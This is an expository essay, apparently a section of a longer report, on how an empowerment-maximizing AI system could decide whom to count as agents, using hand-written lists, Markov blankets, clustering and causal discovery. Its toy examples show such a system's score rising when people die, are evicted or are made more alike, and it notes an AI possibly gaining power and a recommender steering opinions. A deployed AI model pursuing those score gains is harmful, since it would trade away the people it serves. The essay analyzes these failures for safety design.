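| Change | Sum inside the logarithm | $P$ |
|---|---|---|
| None: Ana and Ben have two rooms each | ½ + ½ = 1 | 0 |
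| Cara joins with two rooms | 1.5 | −0.58 |
| Cara joins with eight rooms | 1.125 | −0.17 |
| Ben dies and the designer deletes him | ½ | 1 |
| Ben dies and stays on the list with 0 bits | ½ + 1 = 1.5 | −0.58 |

If the designer removes dead people from the list, Ben's death improves the score by as much as doubling the number of rooms that both people can reach. Keeping him on the list with 0 bits makes his death as bad as losing all his choices, which is much closer to what anyone would want. If the list includes only people currently in the building, evicting Ben also improves the score, so the designer should keep people on the list after they move out.

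Replacing the sum with an average removes the penalty for newcomers, but the score then rises whenever someone worse off than the rest is removed. If Ana has two rooms and Ben has one, the averaged score is 0.42, and it rises to 1 when Ben disappears.

Heitzig and Potham expect trouble "in very large contexts" with population ethics, which compares outcomes in which different people exist, and with deciding who counts as human. Judging by the table, the trouble starts at a much smaller scale, with two people and one death. A designer can avoid the worst of it by fixing the list of people on the day of the decision and using that list to compare all plans. The system would then ignore anyone born later, so harm to next year's children would not count against a plan. The designer could instead add a set number of future people to every plan, but would have to guess what those people will be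 able to do.

### Bodies that are tied together

Listing one agent per body can be a problem when the bodies are physically connected, because one agent's actions can then move another agent's body. Shah and colleagues treated each of two pendulums as an agent even though an elastic tendon joined the tips. Their method calculates how strongly each agent's actions move each pendulum. It counts an agent's effect on its own pendulum as signal and its effect on the other pendulum as noise for the other agent.

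The physics determines the size of these effects, but the modeller decides which count as signal. If the modeller treated the pair as one agent, all four would. Shah and colleagues give each agent its own receiver because each seeks to control only its own future, and they contrast this with a model in which several senders share a receiver. The choice depends on what the agents are for, so an engineer who wanted the pair to lift something together could reasonably model the same tendon with a shared receiver.

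The flock is an easier case, because most of its members barely affect each other. Shah and colleagues measured the influence between pairs of agents at different distances, and found that it was about 700 times weaker in the second-nearest distance band than in the nearest, and trillions of times weaker in the farthest. Treating each body as one agent is harmless for distant pairs, but close neighbours are more like the pendulums.

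What each body senses also matters. In the flock that split into two opposing streams, each agent's empowerment covered only its own heading. In a flock that Charlesworth and Turner simulated in 2019, each agent had a simple retina and tried to keep as many different future views open as possible. Shah and colleagues report that those agents lined up and stayed together. Both models had one agent per body, yet the flocks behaved in nearly opposite ways. The two objectives also differ in other ways, so the senses may not explain the whole contrast.

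### Accounts and roles in place of people

Software usually deals with accounts and roles, so a designer may be tempted to use those as the list of agents. OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how it wants its models to behave, provides one ready-made set of roles. In the October 2026 version, OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

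These roles determine whose instructions a model should follow, not whose options it should enlarge. The Spec is not an empowerment objective, though some of its language sounds similar. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) listed deploying models that "empower developers and users" among the company's needs. OpenAI's announcement of the new version, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, organizes the guidance around five values, including human agency, which Newsroom America describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. A model can follow that guidance without calculating anyone's control or maximizing a total.

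In March 2026, OpenAI stated that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one its models should pursue autonomously. The October revision probably did not change this, since Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them philosophically and practically similar.

A system that used the user role as its unit of control would go wrong whenever a user was not exactly one person. Suppose a family of four shares one account for a heating system with 16 programs, and one parent makes every choice. If the system counts accounts, the family has 4 bits and $P$ is 4, but if it counts people, the parent has 4 bits and the other three have none, so $P$ is −1.61. The system that counts accounts could not raise its score by giving the other three a say.

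A firm with many accounts causes the opposite error. Suppose one manager runs 100 accounts with two options each, while Ana has one account and no choice. The system can give Ana 1,000 options or give each of the firm's accounts a third option. Ana's term can shrink by at most 1, while the accounts' terms shrink by 16.7 in total, so the system chooses the firm. Anonymity makes this worse because the system must then treat the manager's accounts the same as 100 separate people. If the designer lists the manager once, the system chooses Ana.

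The user may also be an AI agent working for a person. Suppose Ana tells her agent which of eight things she wants, and the agent places the order. If it always obeys, Ana has 3 bits of control over the order. If it obeys nine times in ten and otherwise orders one of the other seven things at random, she has about 2.25. If it ignores her, she has none. In all three cases, a system that measures control from the account's actions would record 3 bits, because the agent can order any of the eight things.

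Heitzig and Potham allow only humans on the list, so the designer would have to trace control back to Ana herself. Leaving AI systems off the list also means the score includes no direct penalty for the power they gain. Heitzig and Potham expect that their robot might gain more power than it gives people, for example by doing research whose results only it can understand. They consider it debatable whether this would be a problem if people's power also grew.

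### How far a written list can be trusted

The main advantage of a written list is that people can read it before the system runs. Anyone who saw that Yang's assistant had one name on its list could have predicted the risk to the bystander without running a simulation. A nurse who reads the list for a hospital robot may notice that it includes the staff but not the patients. Boundaries that a system has learned from data are much harder to check this way, because an omission may not appear anywhere as a missing name.

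A designer can also store the list where the system cannot edit it. This works better for names than for descriptions such as "everyone employed here" or "whoever is logged in", because the system can change who fits a description by affecting who has a job or who can log in. Even a list of names needs a component that recognizes that the person at the door is Ana. If that component is part of the learned world model, an error there can drop her from the calculation even though her name is still on the list.

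Whoever writes the list also has interests. In the firm with a manager, a clerk and a technician, the scheduling system chose plan X when it counted the department as one agent. A manager who commissions the system could list the department that way. Every later calculation would be correct, and the clerk would still have no choices. A list that can be inspected helps the clerk only if the clerk can see it and have it changed.

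Lists also go out of date. One person may start taking orders from another who is listed separately, a committee may take over decisions that its members used to make alone, or an employee may hand a job to an AI agent. The names stay the same in each case, and nothing in the procedure prompts the designer to check the list again.

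## Finding agents by statistical separation: Markov blankets

A designer can have the system search its data for agents instead of listing them by hand. One way is to look for parts of the world that affect, and are affected by, everything else only through a boundary. People seem to fit this description. Light affects Ana's brain through her eyes, and her plans affect the door through her hand. A system that could find such boundaries might also find agents that nobody thought to list. The Markov blanket is an exact definition of this kind of boundary.

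### A blanket on a small graph

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the Markov blanket in 1988 as a way to save work when calculating probabilities. Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022), in *The Emperor’s New Markov Blankets*, adapt one of his examples. Movement or a power surge can set off a house alarm, and either a burglar or the neighbour's cat can cause the movement. Two neighbours, Gloria and John, phone the owner when they hear the alarm, but John has tinnitus and sometimes phones when the alarm is silent. With an arrow from each cause to its effect, the graph is:

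- burglar → movement ← cat
- movement → alarm ← power surge
- Gloria's call ← alarm → John's call ← tinnitus

The blanket of a variable consists of its direct causes, its direct effects, and any other direct causes of those effects. John's call has two causes and no effects, so its blanket is the alarm and the tinnitus. Once you know about those two, learning about the burglar, the cat or Gloria doesn't help you predict John's call. The blanket of movement consists of the burglar, the cat, the alarm and the power surge.

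The surge belongs in the blanket even though it is independent of movement. Suppose that each occurs on 10% of nights, and that the alarm sounds whenever either one occurs and at no other time. When the alarm sounds, the chance of movement is 0.10/0.19, or about 53%. That chance rises to 100% if we learn there was no surge, and falls to 10% if we learn there was one. Once the alarm is known, the surge carries information about movement, so a set that leaves it out is not a shield.

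The definition extends to groups of variables. If $Z$ is the inside, $S$ the outside and $B$ the candidate blanket, then $B$ is a blanket when

$$p(z,s\mid b)=p(z\mid b)\,p(s\mid b)$$

for all their values. The leak is the conditional mutual information $I(Z;S\mid B)$, which is the number of bits that the outside still reveals about the inside once the blanket is known. A true blanket leaks 0 bits.

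*A Recursive Decomposition Framework for Causal Structure Learning* (2026) restates the standard result that in a graph without loops, each variable has exactly one minimal blanket, provided that no influences in the data cancel out by coincidence. Once someone has chosen the inside, they can therefore calculate its blanket, but the definition doesn't specify how to choose the inside.

### From a shield to the edge of an agent

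The neuroscientist Karl Friston gave Markov blankets a much larger role in his free energy principle, which describes living things as systems that keep their own sensations unsurprising. He uses a blanket to separate each living thing from its surroundings, and divides the blanket into a part that carries influence inward and a part that carries it outward. Andrew Critch's *«Boundaries», Part 3a* uses nearly the same division to define the boundary of a living system for work on AI safety.

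| Friston's term | Critch's term | Example for Ana | No direct influence from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | Viscera ($V$) | Her brain | The environment |
| Sensory | Passive boundary ($P$) | Her eyes and ears | Her brain |
| Active | Active boundary ($A$) | Her hands and voice | The environment |
| External | Environment ($E$) | The door, Ben, the street | Her brain |

This division is attractive for measuring empowerment because a blanket found in the data would supply both ends of the channel that Klyubin and colleagues had to specify by hand. The active variables would be the actions, and the sensory variables would register their outcomes. The system could then calculate the channel's capacity without anyone having named an agent.

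In 2013 Friston simulated a "primordial soup" of particles that affect only their close neighbours. He drew a graph of which particles affected which electrochemically, took the eight most tightly coupled nodes as the inside, and found their Markov blanket. Spatially, the blanket surrounded the inside like a cell membrane. Bruineberg and colleagues find this result unsurprising in a dense soup with short-range forces. They also object that Friston chose the size of the inside arbitrarily and did not explain why the graph ignored the Newtonian forces in the same simulation.

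Real boundaries leak, so Critch asks only for an approximate blanket and measures the leak in each direction. Infiltration is the information that passes from the environment into a system's interior and actions without going through its senses:

$$\text{infiltration}_t=I\big((V_{t+1},A_{t+1});E_t\mid V_t,A_t,P_t\big)$$

Exfiltration is the reverse, when information passes from the interior to the outside without going through the system's actions. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets*, which explains Critch's definition in plainer terms, gives airborne viruses as an example of a leak inward and mind-reading as one of a leak outward. Critch also requires the boundary and interior to make decisions that maintain the boundary, so a sealed jar, which does nothing to stay sealed, would not qualify even if it passed the statistical test.

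### Agents that move

Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, published an argument, which he credited to Sam Eisenstat, against this whole approach. Suppose the world model has one variable for each place at each moment, recording what is there. A grasshopper jumps left or right depending on what it sees. If it jumps left, the variables for the left-hand patch describe a grasshopper, and otherwise they describe only grass. No fixed set of variables can always contain the whole grasshopper and nothing else, because a set that includes the left-hand patch will sometimes contain grass, and a set that omits it will sometimes miss the grasshopper.

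Watching which way the grasshopper jumps does not help, because a Markov blanket depends on the variables' probabilities before anyone observes their values. The modeller could add a variable for "the grasshopper, wherever it is", but defining it would require having already found the grasshopper, which is what the blanket was meant to do.

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, replied that this applies only when a blanket must be a set of the graph's own nodes. A blanket can also consist of quantities calculated from the nodes, such as the temperature of the grasshopper's surface, wherever that surface is. Wentworth agreed, though, that the simplest version of the approach lacks some account of where the agent is. Demski later withdrew the argument, and *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* now lists it as "no longer endorsed".

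The reply has a drawback for measuring control, which Demski raised in the same exchange. In an ordinary causal graph, an arrow shows what would change if somebody acted. A quantity calculated from many nodes has no arrows of its own, so it may separate the inside from the outside without showing which changes are inputs and which are outputs, a distinction that measuring empowerment requires.

### Labels that travel with the object

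Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, built a procedure for boundaries that move. It starts from measurements of many small elements over time, such as the positions of balls or the temperature at each point along a fuse. It assumes that a few hidden variables drive all these elements, in three groups: $s$ for the environment, $b$ for the boundary and $z$ for the inside. In the simplest version, the hidden variables change from one moment to the next according to

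$$\begin{pmatrix}s'\\b'\\z'\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}A_{ss}&A_{sb}&0\\A_{bs}&A_{bb}&A_{bz}\\0&A_{zb}&A_{zz}\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}s\\b\\z\end{pmatrix}+\text{noise}$$

The two zeros make this a blanket, because they prevent the environment and the inside from affecting each other directly.

At every moment, each element is also labelled as environment, boundary or inside. The label determines which group of hidden variables drives the element. An element's label can change, but it cannot switch directly between environment and inside. A molecule that enters a cell must therefore be labelled as boundary for some time.

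The program alternates between estimating the labels given the hidden variables and estimating the hidden variables given the labels, updating its estimate of the rules of motion as it goes. Different starting points can lead to different answers, so Beck and Ramstead ran it at least ten times on each problem and kept the run with the best score. The score rewards a close fit to the data and penalizes complexity.

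The penalty for complexity is essential because having a blanket is not enough to make something an object. Beck and Ramstead point out that every element has a blanket at every moment, and that the number of possible blankets grows explosively with the size of the system. They therefore also require the division to give the simplest description of the system as a whole.

They tested the procedure on four simulations. The first was Newton's cradle, a row of five hanging balls that pass a knock from one end to the other. The second was a burning fuse, and the third was the Lorenz attractor, a single point that travels chaotically around two loops.

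| Simulation | Inside | Boundary | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cradle, most common answer | Moving balls | Balls at the instant of collision | Balls at rest |
| Cradle, second answer | Moving ball on one side | Balls at rest | Moving ball on the other side |
| Burning fuse | Flame | Front and back of the flame | Burned and unburned fuse |
| Lorenz attractor | The point near the left loop | The point while crossing over | The point near the right loop |

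The fuse is the clearest success. A flame consists of different matter at every moment, so no fixed set of elements could describe it, yet the labels followed the flame along the fuse until it went out. Some runs labelled the burned part of the fuse as the object instead, but those runs scored lower.

The fourth simulation was a swarm of particles that formed a nucleus surrounded by a membrane. The program had room for 11 objects and found five: the initial disorder, an early and a late form of the membrane, and an early and a late form of the nucleus. It counted the membrane as two objects because the membrane's behaviour changed. If a system did this with people, somebody who changed jobs might be counted as a new agent. The system would then have the same trouble with agents joining and leaving as a hand-written list does, even if nobody had moved or died.

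None of these objects is an agent in the everyday sense. The two answers for the cradle both reasonably describe the same balls, and in the second the labels "object" and "environment" are interchangeable. In the Lorenz simulation, one point is the object on the left and the environment on the right. Beck and Ramstead claim only that good labels help with prediction and compress the data, not that they have metaphysical significance. *Design, Cups, and Blankets* (2026), which applies the procedure to product design, notes that the procedure is given no guidance about what the boundary it finds should mean or do.

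Beck and Ramstead's version is also unreliable for forecasting, because it treats every nonlinear effect as noise and its labels drift toward uniformity when there are no new observations. An empowerment-maximizing system has to compare futures it has not observed, so it would need at least the more elaborate version they plan.

### Clusters that merge when they leak

A simpler procedure looks for agents directly in unlabelled recordings. It has five steps:

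1. Discard the variables that hardly change.
2. Group the rest into $N$ clusters, putting variables together when they share a lot of information.
3. Test whether each cluster has a blanket, allowing a leak of up to some tolerance $\varepsilon$.
4. If the test fails, reduce $N$ and go back to step 2.
5. Sort the variables of each cluster into sensory, active and internal, and treat all others as external.

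The tolerance is necessary because real agents always leak, but the number of bits can be a poor guide to how much a leak matters. Suppose Ana makes a yes-or-no choice every minute, with either answer equally likely. One time in ten, something in the environment sets her answer without passing through her senses. The infiltration is only about 0.007 bits per choice, which falls within a tolerance of 0.01. If the environment set half her answers, the infiltration would be only 0.19 bits. A much stricter tolerance requires much more data, because with 100 observations, two unrelated coin flips appear to share about 0.007 bits on average by chance.

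In trials on simulated controllers in a shared environment, the procedure could recover simple agents, but it needed many observations. It put variables that rarely changed in the wrong group, and the simulation had to include frequent changes before the results were useful. Agents that interacted or shared resources quickly merged into one. The procedure also grouped solar panels that all responded to sunlight in the same way into one agent, even though the panels stood apart and had no effect on each other.

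#### Close teams

The method's design leads it to merge interacting agents. When a cluster isn't statistically separate from what lies outside it, the method can only respond by using fewer clusters. A single cluster containing every active variable always passes, because nothing is left outside it. The method may therefore treat people who work closely together as one unit.

What the system records can matter as much as how close the people are. Suppose Ana picks one of two rooms at random and tells Ben, who goes to the same room 90% of the time. Ana's plan and Ben's movement share about 0.53 bits of information. If the system records their conversation, it can separate the two, because Ben's movement reveals nothing more about Ana's plan once the message is known. If the conversation is missing from the data, they look like parts of one agent. Adding a microphone could therefore turn one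 agent into two, even if Ana and Ben behave exactly as before. An unrecorded common cause, such as a text that two strangers both receive, can also make them look like one agent.

The people with the least control are the most exposed to being merged with someone else and losing their choices. In the earlier example of the firm, the scheduling system chose plan X, which left the clerk no choice, whenever the clerk shared a unit with somebody else. Suppose the clerk's movements follow orders that the manager gives in person. They then depend strongly on the manager's plans, so the procedure is likely to merge the clerk and the manager into one unit, in which case the system chooses plan X.

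If the clerk's routine never varies, the first step may discard the clerk. The population score $P$ for the remaining two people is 2.83 under plan X and 1 under plan Y, so plan X again scores higher. In both cases, the clerk's lack of freedom removes the clerk from the count.

#### People who behave alike

The solar panels became one agent partly because of the order of the steps. If each panel responds to sunlight in a fixed way, any two panels are independent once the sunlight is known, so counting each panel as a separate agent would also pass the blanket test. But before applying that test, the procedure groups variables by shared information, and identical panels share as much as possible.

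Ten workers who start, pause and finish at the same bell would look much like the panels. Suppose each can always choose between two options, but all ten have always made the same choice as one another. Modeled as ten separate agents, they have 10 bits in total, and $P$ is −2.32. If the system instead models them as one agent with one two-way choice, the total falls to 1 bit but $P$ rises to 1. A system maximizing $P$ could therefore gain from making people more alike.

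Merging is sometimes correct, however. If the manager's 100 accounts from the earlier example act together, clustering would combine them into one agent, and Ana would no longer lose out to them. But a hundred accounts controlled by one person and a hundred workers following the same bell can produce identical records. We can tell from the statistics that the members of each group act together, but not whether any of them could have acted differently.

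### Cells, people and groups

Even with perfect data and no leaks, blankets would not provide a single list of agents. In a chain of command where a director speaks only to a supervisor, and the supervisor speaks to the workers, the supervisor is a blanket between the director and the workers. Either the workers or the director could be the inside, because the equation is the same both ways.

Blankets can also sit inside other blankets. *As One and Many* (Waade, Olesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a hierarchy in which cells form organs, organs form bodies and bodies form human groups, and each level can have its own blanket. The paper uses active inference, the branch of Friston's theory that covers perception and action. In that theory, anything that maintains a blanket can be modelled as an agent with beliefs and preferences.

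The researchers simulated a group of this kind to see how its apparent psychology relates to that of its members. One member observed the environment and passed on what it saw, between 4 and 100 internal members each chose an action, and another member turned their choices into a single action for the group. The task was to choose repeatedly among three slot machines, which gave the usually preferred result 80%, 20% and 20% of the time. They then estimated the group's precision, or how consistently it chose the option that looked best, from its inputs and outputs alone.

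A group of identical members had the same precision as each member. When the members' precision varied, the group's precision roughly followed their average. When the last member always took the most popular action, instead of choosing in proportion to the votes, the group appeared far more precise than its members. When the members wanted different things, the group appeared much less precise because their votes conflicted.

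These results would affect a measure that allows for human error, such as the Heitzig–Potham measure, which has a similar setting, $\beta$. With $\zeta=2$, lowering $\beta$ from 3 to 1 means that power stops rising at about two options instead of 19. If a designer treated a committee as one person and estimated $\beta$ from its decisions, disagreement among the members would look like one person's errors. A system trying to help the committee might then cut its options to two, even though every member could handle far more.

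Waade and colleagues arranged the members into a blanket by hand, so their experiment did not test whether an algorithm would find the group. Also, not every collection of agents can be described as a larger agent of the same sort. In *Spin glass systems as collective active inference* (2022), Heins and colleagues proved that a certain collection of simple agents is equivalent to one larger system drawing inferences. The equivalence no longer held when they made simple changes to the agents or to how the agents interacted.

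Groups can still do things that justify describing them as wholes. *Collective Sensing as Emergent Bayesian Inference* (2026) models a school of fish as one agent that estimates which way the water gets darker, and notes that such groups can sense things that no single member can. Similarly, the trio in plan J controlled an outcome that no member could influence alone.

Nested blankets are not a partition, because Ana can be inside her own blanket, her team's and her firm's at once. A system that counted every level would credit the same action several times. The designer has to choose a level before using any of the formulas for combining people's control, but the blankets are equally valid at every level.

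### Whether the boundary is in the world or in the model

Bruineberg and colleagues object to treating a Markov blanket as an agent's real boundary. They distinguish "Pearl blankets", which are tools for working with a graph, from "Friston blankets", which are supposed to be physical boundaries. A blanket depends on the graph, and the graph depends on which variables the modeller included and how finely those variables divide the world. Inferring a Friston blanket from a Pearl blanket therefore mistakes a feature of the model for a feature of the world, unless the modeller adds and defends further assumptions.

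Their example is the knee-jerk reflex. Either a doctor's hammer or a command from the patient's brain can activate neurons in the patient's spine, which then make the leg move. If the brain's command is the inside, its blanket includes the spinal neurons, which it affects. The blanket must also include the hammer, because the hammer is another cause of the neurons' activity, so the doctor's hammer becomes part of the patient's boundary. If the spinal neurons are the inside instead, a similar problem arises, because a stranger could kick the leg, and the kick would then belong to the blanket.

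The same thing happens wherever two people can affect one object, which is normal for a system that looks after a population. Ana and Ben, for example, can both open the door they share. If the inside includes Ana's hand, the blanket includes the door and also Ben's hand, because his hand is another cause of the door's position. A system that treated everything in the blanket as Ana's would credit her with what Ben does.

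In a commentary published with the journal version of the article, Friston rejects the distinction. He says his blankets are Pearl's, applied to systems that change over time, and are meant to model the actual boundaries of living things. He agrees that no blanket or scale is privileged, but denies that this makes the choice arbitrary, since there can be many real ways to divide the same system. In another commentary, *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022) see value in the distinction but propose a continuum between the two readings rather than a sharp line.

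Other commentators went further than the original critics. Marco Facchin argues that it is circular to use even Pearl's version to find a system's boundary, because one must identify the system before calculating its blanket. Aguilera and Buckley (2022), in *Recurrent, nonequilibrium systems and the Markov blanket assumption*, question whether living things have blankets at all. The idea comes from graphs without loops, whereas organisms and their surroundings constantly affect each other. Such loops spread dependence throughout the system, so true blankets should be rare.

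Beck and Ramstead address some of these problems. They define blankets over whole histories instead of typical states, which avoids some of the technical problems with loops. Their program also avoids Facchin's circle in practice, because it estimates the inside and the boundary together. But it does so by selecting for simple descriptions, and the simplest description of a firm might well include its departments but not its individual clerks.

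Friston's reply is less useful to a designer than it may be to a biologist. If a person and a firm both have real boundaries, a system can treat either one as the agent without making a factual mistake, but which one it picks can reverse its decision, as it did for the manager and the clerk.

### Equal records with unequal control

Separation tests are useful for questions about dependence. If two people on a hand-written list have recently begun to act in unison, the test would show rising dependence between them, and someone could then investigate whether one is now taking orders from the other. A cluster that matches no name on the list might be a person the designer forgot, but it might also be a thermostat, because the test doesn't distinguish things whose control matters from things whose control doesn't.

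The tests also depend mostly on outward signs. Nobody can record the internal variables of a person's mind the way a simulation records those of a controller, so for the agents that Heitzig and Potham want to count, the system has to work with movements, messages and purchases.

Even complete recordings would not show which actions were available but never taken, and empowerment depends on those too. Suppose Ana and Ben each have a corridor with eight doors, and each has used only the first door every day for a year. All eight of Ana's doors are unlocked, but Ben's are locked except for the first. Their movements are identical, so any method that uses only those movements will draw the same boundary around each of them. Yet Ana has 3 bits of empowerment and Ben has none, a difference that somebody could detect only by trying the other doors. *Redressing the Emperor in Causal Clothing* (2022)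 makes a related criticism of Friston's blankets, that they obscure the difference between learning by watching and learning by intervening.

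## Finding agents by experiment: causal discovery

An experiment can show the difference between Ana's corridor and Ben's, which a year of records could not. Suppose lunch has always been behind the first door of each corridor, and then somebody moves it behind the fifth and tells Ana and Ben. Ana changes her route, but Ben can't because his fifth door is locked.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) bases its definition of agency on this kind of test. It defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy (its rule for choosing actions) if its actions affected the world differently. In the paper's example, a firm that sets its price to maximize profit is an agent because it would charge a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. Although a rock may happen to be the perfect size to block a pipe, it is not an agent, because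 it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

Thermostats are a borderline case. If somebody rewired a heater so that it cooled the room, the existing thermostat would keep turning it on in the cold, so by this definition the thermostat alone is not an agent. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Kenton and colleagues treat most trained AI systems the same way, because the training process adapts but the finished policy usually doesn't.

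If the system records only which room Ben ends up in, his behaviour stays the same when lunch moves, so the test classes him as a non-agent, like the rock. An empowerment-maximizing system that relied on the test could then leave Ben off its list of agents, even though he is the person who most needs an open door.

### The mouse on the ice

Kenton and colleagues illustrate their method with a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses to go left or right ($D$). The floor is icy, so the mouse's position ($X$) matches its choice with probability $p=0.75$, and otherwise it slides the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability $q=0.9$ and on the left otherwise. The mouse's utility ($U$) is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't.

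Each of these three variables has a mechanism, the rule that determines how it depends on its causes. The mechanism of $X$ is the slipperiness of the ice, the mechanism of $U$ is where the cheese tends to be, and the mechanism of $D$ is the mouse's decision rule. Picking the mouse up once and putting it on the left changes $X$ but not its mechanism. Changing how slippery the ice is for all the trials, so that the mouse has time to learn about it, changes the mechanism of $X$ and is therefore a mechanism intervention.

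If the mouse heads right, it gets the cheese with probability $pq+(1-p)(1-q)$.

| Conditions | Chance of cheese, heading right | Chance of cheese, heading left | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: $p=0.75$, $q=0.9$ | 70% | 30% | Right |
| Cheese usually on the left: $q=0.1$ | 30% | 70% | Left |
| Ice usually reverses the move: $p=0.25$ | 30% | 70% | Left |
| Cheese only slightly more often on the right: $q=0.6$ | 55% | 45% | Right |

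Two algorithms turn experiments like these into a list of agents. The first one finds out what responds to what, and the second assigns the labels. Together they work as follows:

1. Hold everything else fixed, change one mechanism, and record which other mechanisms respond. The mouse's decision rule responds to the cheese and to the ice. The cheese and the ice respond to nothing.
2. Check whether the mouse cares about a variable for its own sake. If the experimenter hands out cheese at random, wherever the mouse is standing, the mouse stops adapting to the ice. Its position therefore mattered only as a way of getting cheese. The response to the cheese passes this check, because $U$ has no further effects to cut off.
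3. Check that the response depends on what the action achieves. If the experimenter makes the mouse's position independent of its choice, the mouse stops adapting to the cheese as well, as an agent should.
4. Call a response "terminal" if it passes both checks. The variable that responds is a decision, and the variable it responds to is a utility. Everything else is chance.
5. Assign decisions and utilities to the same agent if terminal responses connect them, directly or through a chain.

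For the mouse, this gives one decision ($D$), one utility ($U$), one chance variable ($X$) and one agent. In the last row of the table, moving $q$ from 0.9 to 0.6 makes the mouse less successful but leaves its best choice unchanged, so an experimenter who tried only small changes like this one would see no response and miss the agent.

Step 5 is necessary because agents act more than once. Without it, the algorithm would count Ana on Monday and Ana on Tuesday as two agents. In another of the paper's examples, an agent makes two decisions in a row that serve the same utility, and a human may override either one. The algorithm correctly assigns both decisions to a single agent.

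These experiments can settle some cases that clustering by statistical separation cannot, such as the hundred workers with one bell and the manager's hundred accounts. If an employer offers one worker a bonus for finishing early, only that worker has a reason to act differently. If all the accounts contribute to the manager's income, changing how that income is calculated can alter the behaviour of all of them. The experiments also distinguish a person from a thermostat, at least if the model excludes the thermostat's designers.

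Causal discovery can also reveal what a system is trying to influence. Kenton and colleagues discuss a content recommender that maximizes the clicks predicted by a model of the user. An earlier analysis found that this design had no incentive to change people's opinions. But if the model is built from data on past users, a change in how people's opinions respond to content would change the predicted clicks, and therefore the recommendations. In that case, the recommender adapts to its own effect on opinions, which is the paper's test for influencing them in a goal-directed way.

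### What has to be true for the method to work

Kenton and colleagues prove that their algorithms recover the correct agents, decisions and utilities under five assumptions. In plain terms:

- Each agent has utilities of its own, every one of its decisions can affect at least one of them, and all its decisions and utilities are connected.
- Every agent responds to every change with the best policy available, given what the others do.
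- An agent that is indifferent between two policies always breaks the tie in the same way.
- Only decision rules show terminal responses.
- The experimenter can make any variable depend on its causes in any way, or ignore them altogether, and the agents find out.

Under weaker conditions, the method still finds any decision whose consequences are in the model and matter enough to the agent, but it may also label other things as decisions.

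The second assumption is the least realistic for people. The Heitzig–Potham measure allows for human error, but the proof here assumes there is none. A related result suggests that causal discovery may still work when errors are small. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) describes simulations that infer the causes in an environment from an agent's policy, much as one could learn about two diseases by watching how a doctor's treatments change when one of them disappears. The method identified the causal structure with high accuracy even when the agent sometimes chose the worse option. But those simulations started with a known agent, so they did not test whether errors would make an agent harder to find.

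The first assumption causes more trouble for a system that has to count people. It rules out a person with two unrelated goals because, as Kenton and colleagues explain, no experiment could show whether unrelated decisions belong to one agent or two. Suppose Ana has a two-way choice at work and another in her garden, and neither affects the other. Counted as one agent, she has 2 bits, and the population score $P$ for her alone is 2. If the algorithm splits her into a worker and a gardener with 1 bit each, $P$ falls to 0.

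The assumption also excludes anyone whose actions affect their own utility only through someone else's reaction. Kenton and colleagues give an abstract two-agent example that fits a clerk and a manager. The clerk's care affects the manager's results, and the manager decides whether to renew the clerk's contract. The clerk works carefully because managers tend to keep careful clerks. But the algorithm holds the manager's decision rule fixed while it tests the clerk. If that fixed rule ignores the clerk's work, the clerk gains nothing by being careful and so doesn't respond. The algorithm then labels the clerk's behaviour as chance and finds only one agent, the manager.

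### Two agents that are also one

An actor-critic system, a common design in reinforcement learning, has an actor that chooses actions and a critic that predicts how much reward each action will bring. The actor's utility is the critic's prediction for the action the actor takes. The critic's utility is higher the closer its prediction is to the actual reward.

Suppose the first of two actions leads to a good state 20% of the time and the second 80% of the time. Reward arrives 90% of the time in the good state and 10% of the time in the bad one. The critic predicts 0.26 for the first action and 0.74 for the second, so the actor takes the second. If an experimenter swaps the 20% and the 80%, the critic swaps its predictions and the actor changes its action. If the experimenter also freezes the critic's predictions, the actor keeps taking the second action. The critic therefore responds to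 the world, while the actor responds only to the critic, and the algorithms find two agents with different utilities.

A modeller who leaves out the critic and includes only the action, the state and the reward will find one agent that maximizes reward. Kenton and colleagues accept both this coarse description and the finer one, which includes the critic, as accurate. The coarse description makes it easier to see that the whole system has an incentive to influence the state. This is hard to see in the finer description, because the actor is optimized only for a high prediction from the critic, and the critic only for accuracy.

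They did not prove that the coarse description was legitimate, but *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) did. It counts a coarse model as a valid abstraction of a fine one if every experiment that can be translated from the fine model into the coarse one has the same result in both. The one-agent model of the actor-critic system meets this condition exactly. It makes no predictions about experiments that change the critic directly, because it doesn't include the critic.

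The same relation can hold between two people. If a buyer always orders whatever an analyst rates highest, a fine model represents them as two people and a coarse one as a single purchasing department. Both models can predict the orders equally well, so a designer can't choose between them on accuracy.

### A human and a robot with the same goal

In an assistance game, a human and a robot share one utility, but only the human knows what it depends on. The human acts, the robot watches and acts, and then each acts again. Researchers proposed this game as a model of how a helpful robot should behave. When Kenton and colleagues applied their algorithms to it, the first gave what they believe is the correct account of what responds to what. The second assigned all four decisions to one agent, which they acknowledge is wrong.

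The mistake comes from step 5. All four decisions are connected because they respond to the same utility, just as one agent's decisions on different days are. The algorithm therefore cannot distinguish a user from a robot that fully shares the user's goal, and merging them would count the robot's options as the user's control.

Kenton and colleagues suggest that a condition called sufficient recall might separate the two. An agent with sufficient recall can settle its decision rules in some order, because they don't depend on each other in a circle. The human's and the robot's rules do, since the best way to signal depends on how the robot will interpret the signal, and the best way to interpret it depends on how the human signals. An algorithm could take such a circle as a sign of two agents.

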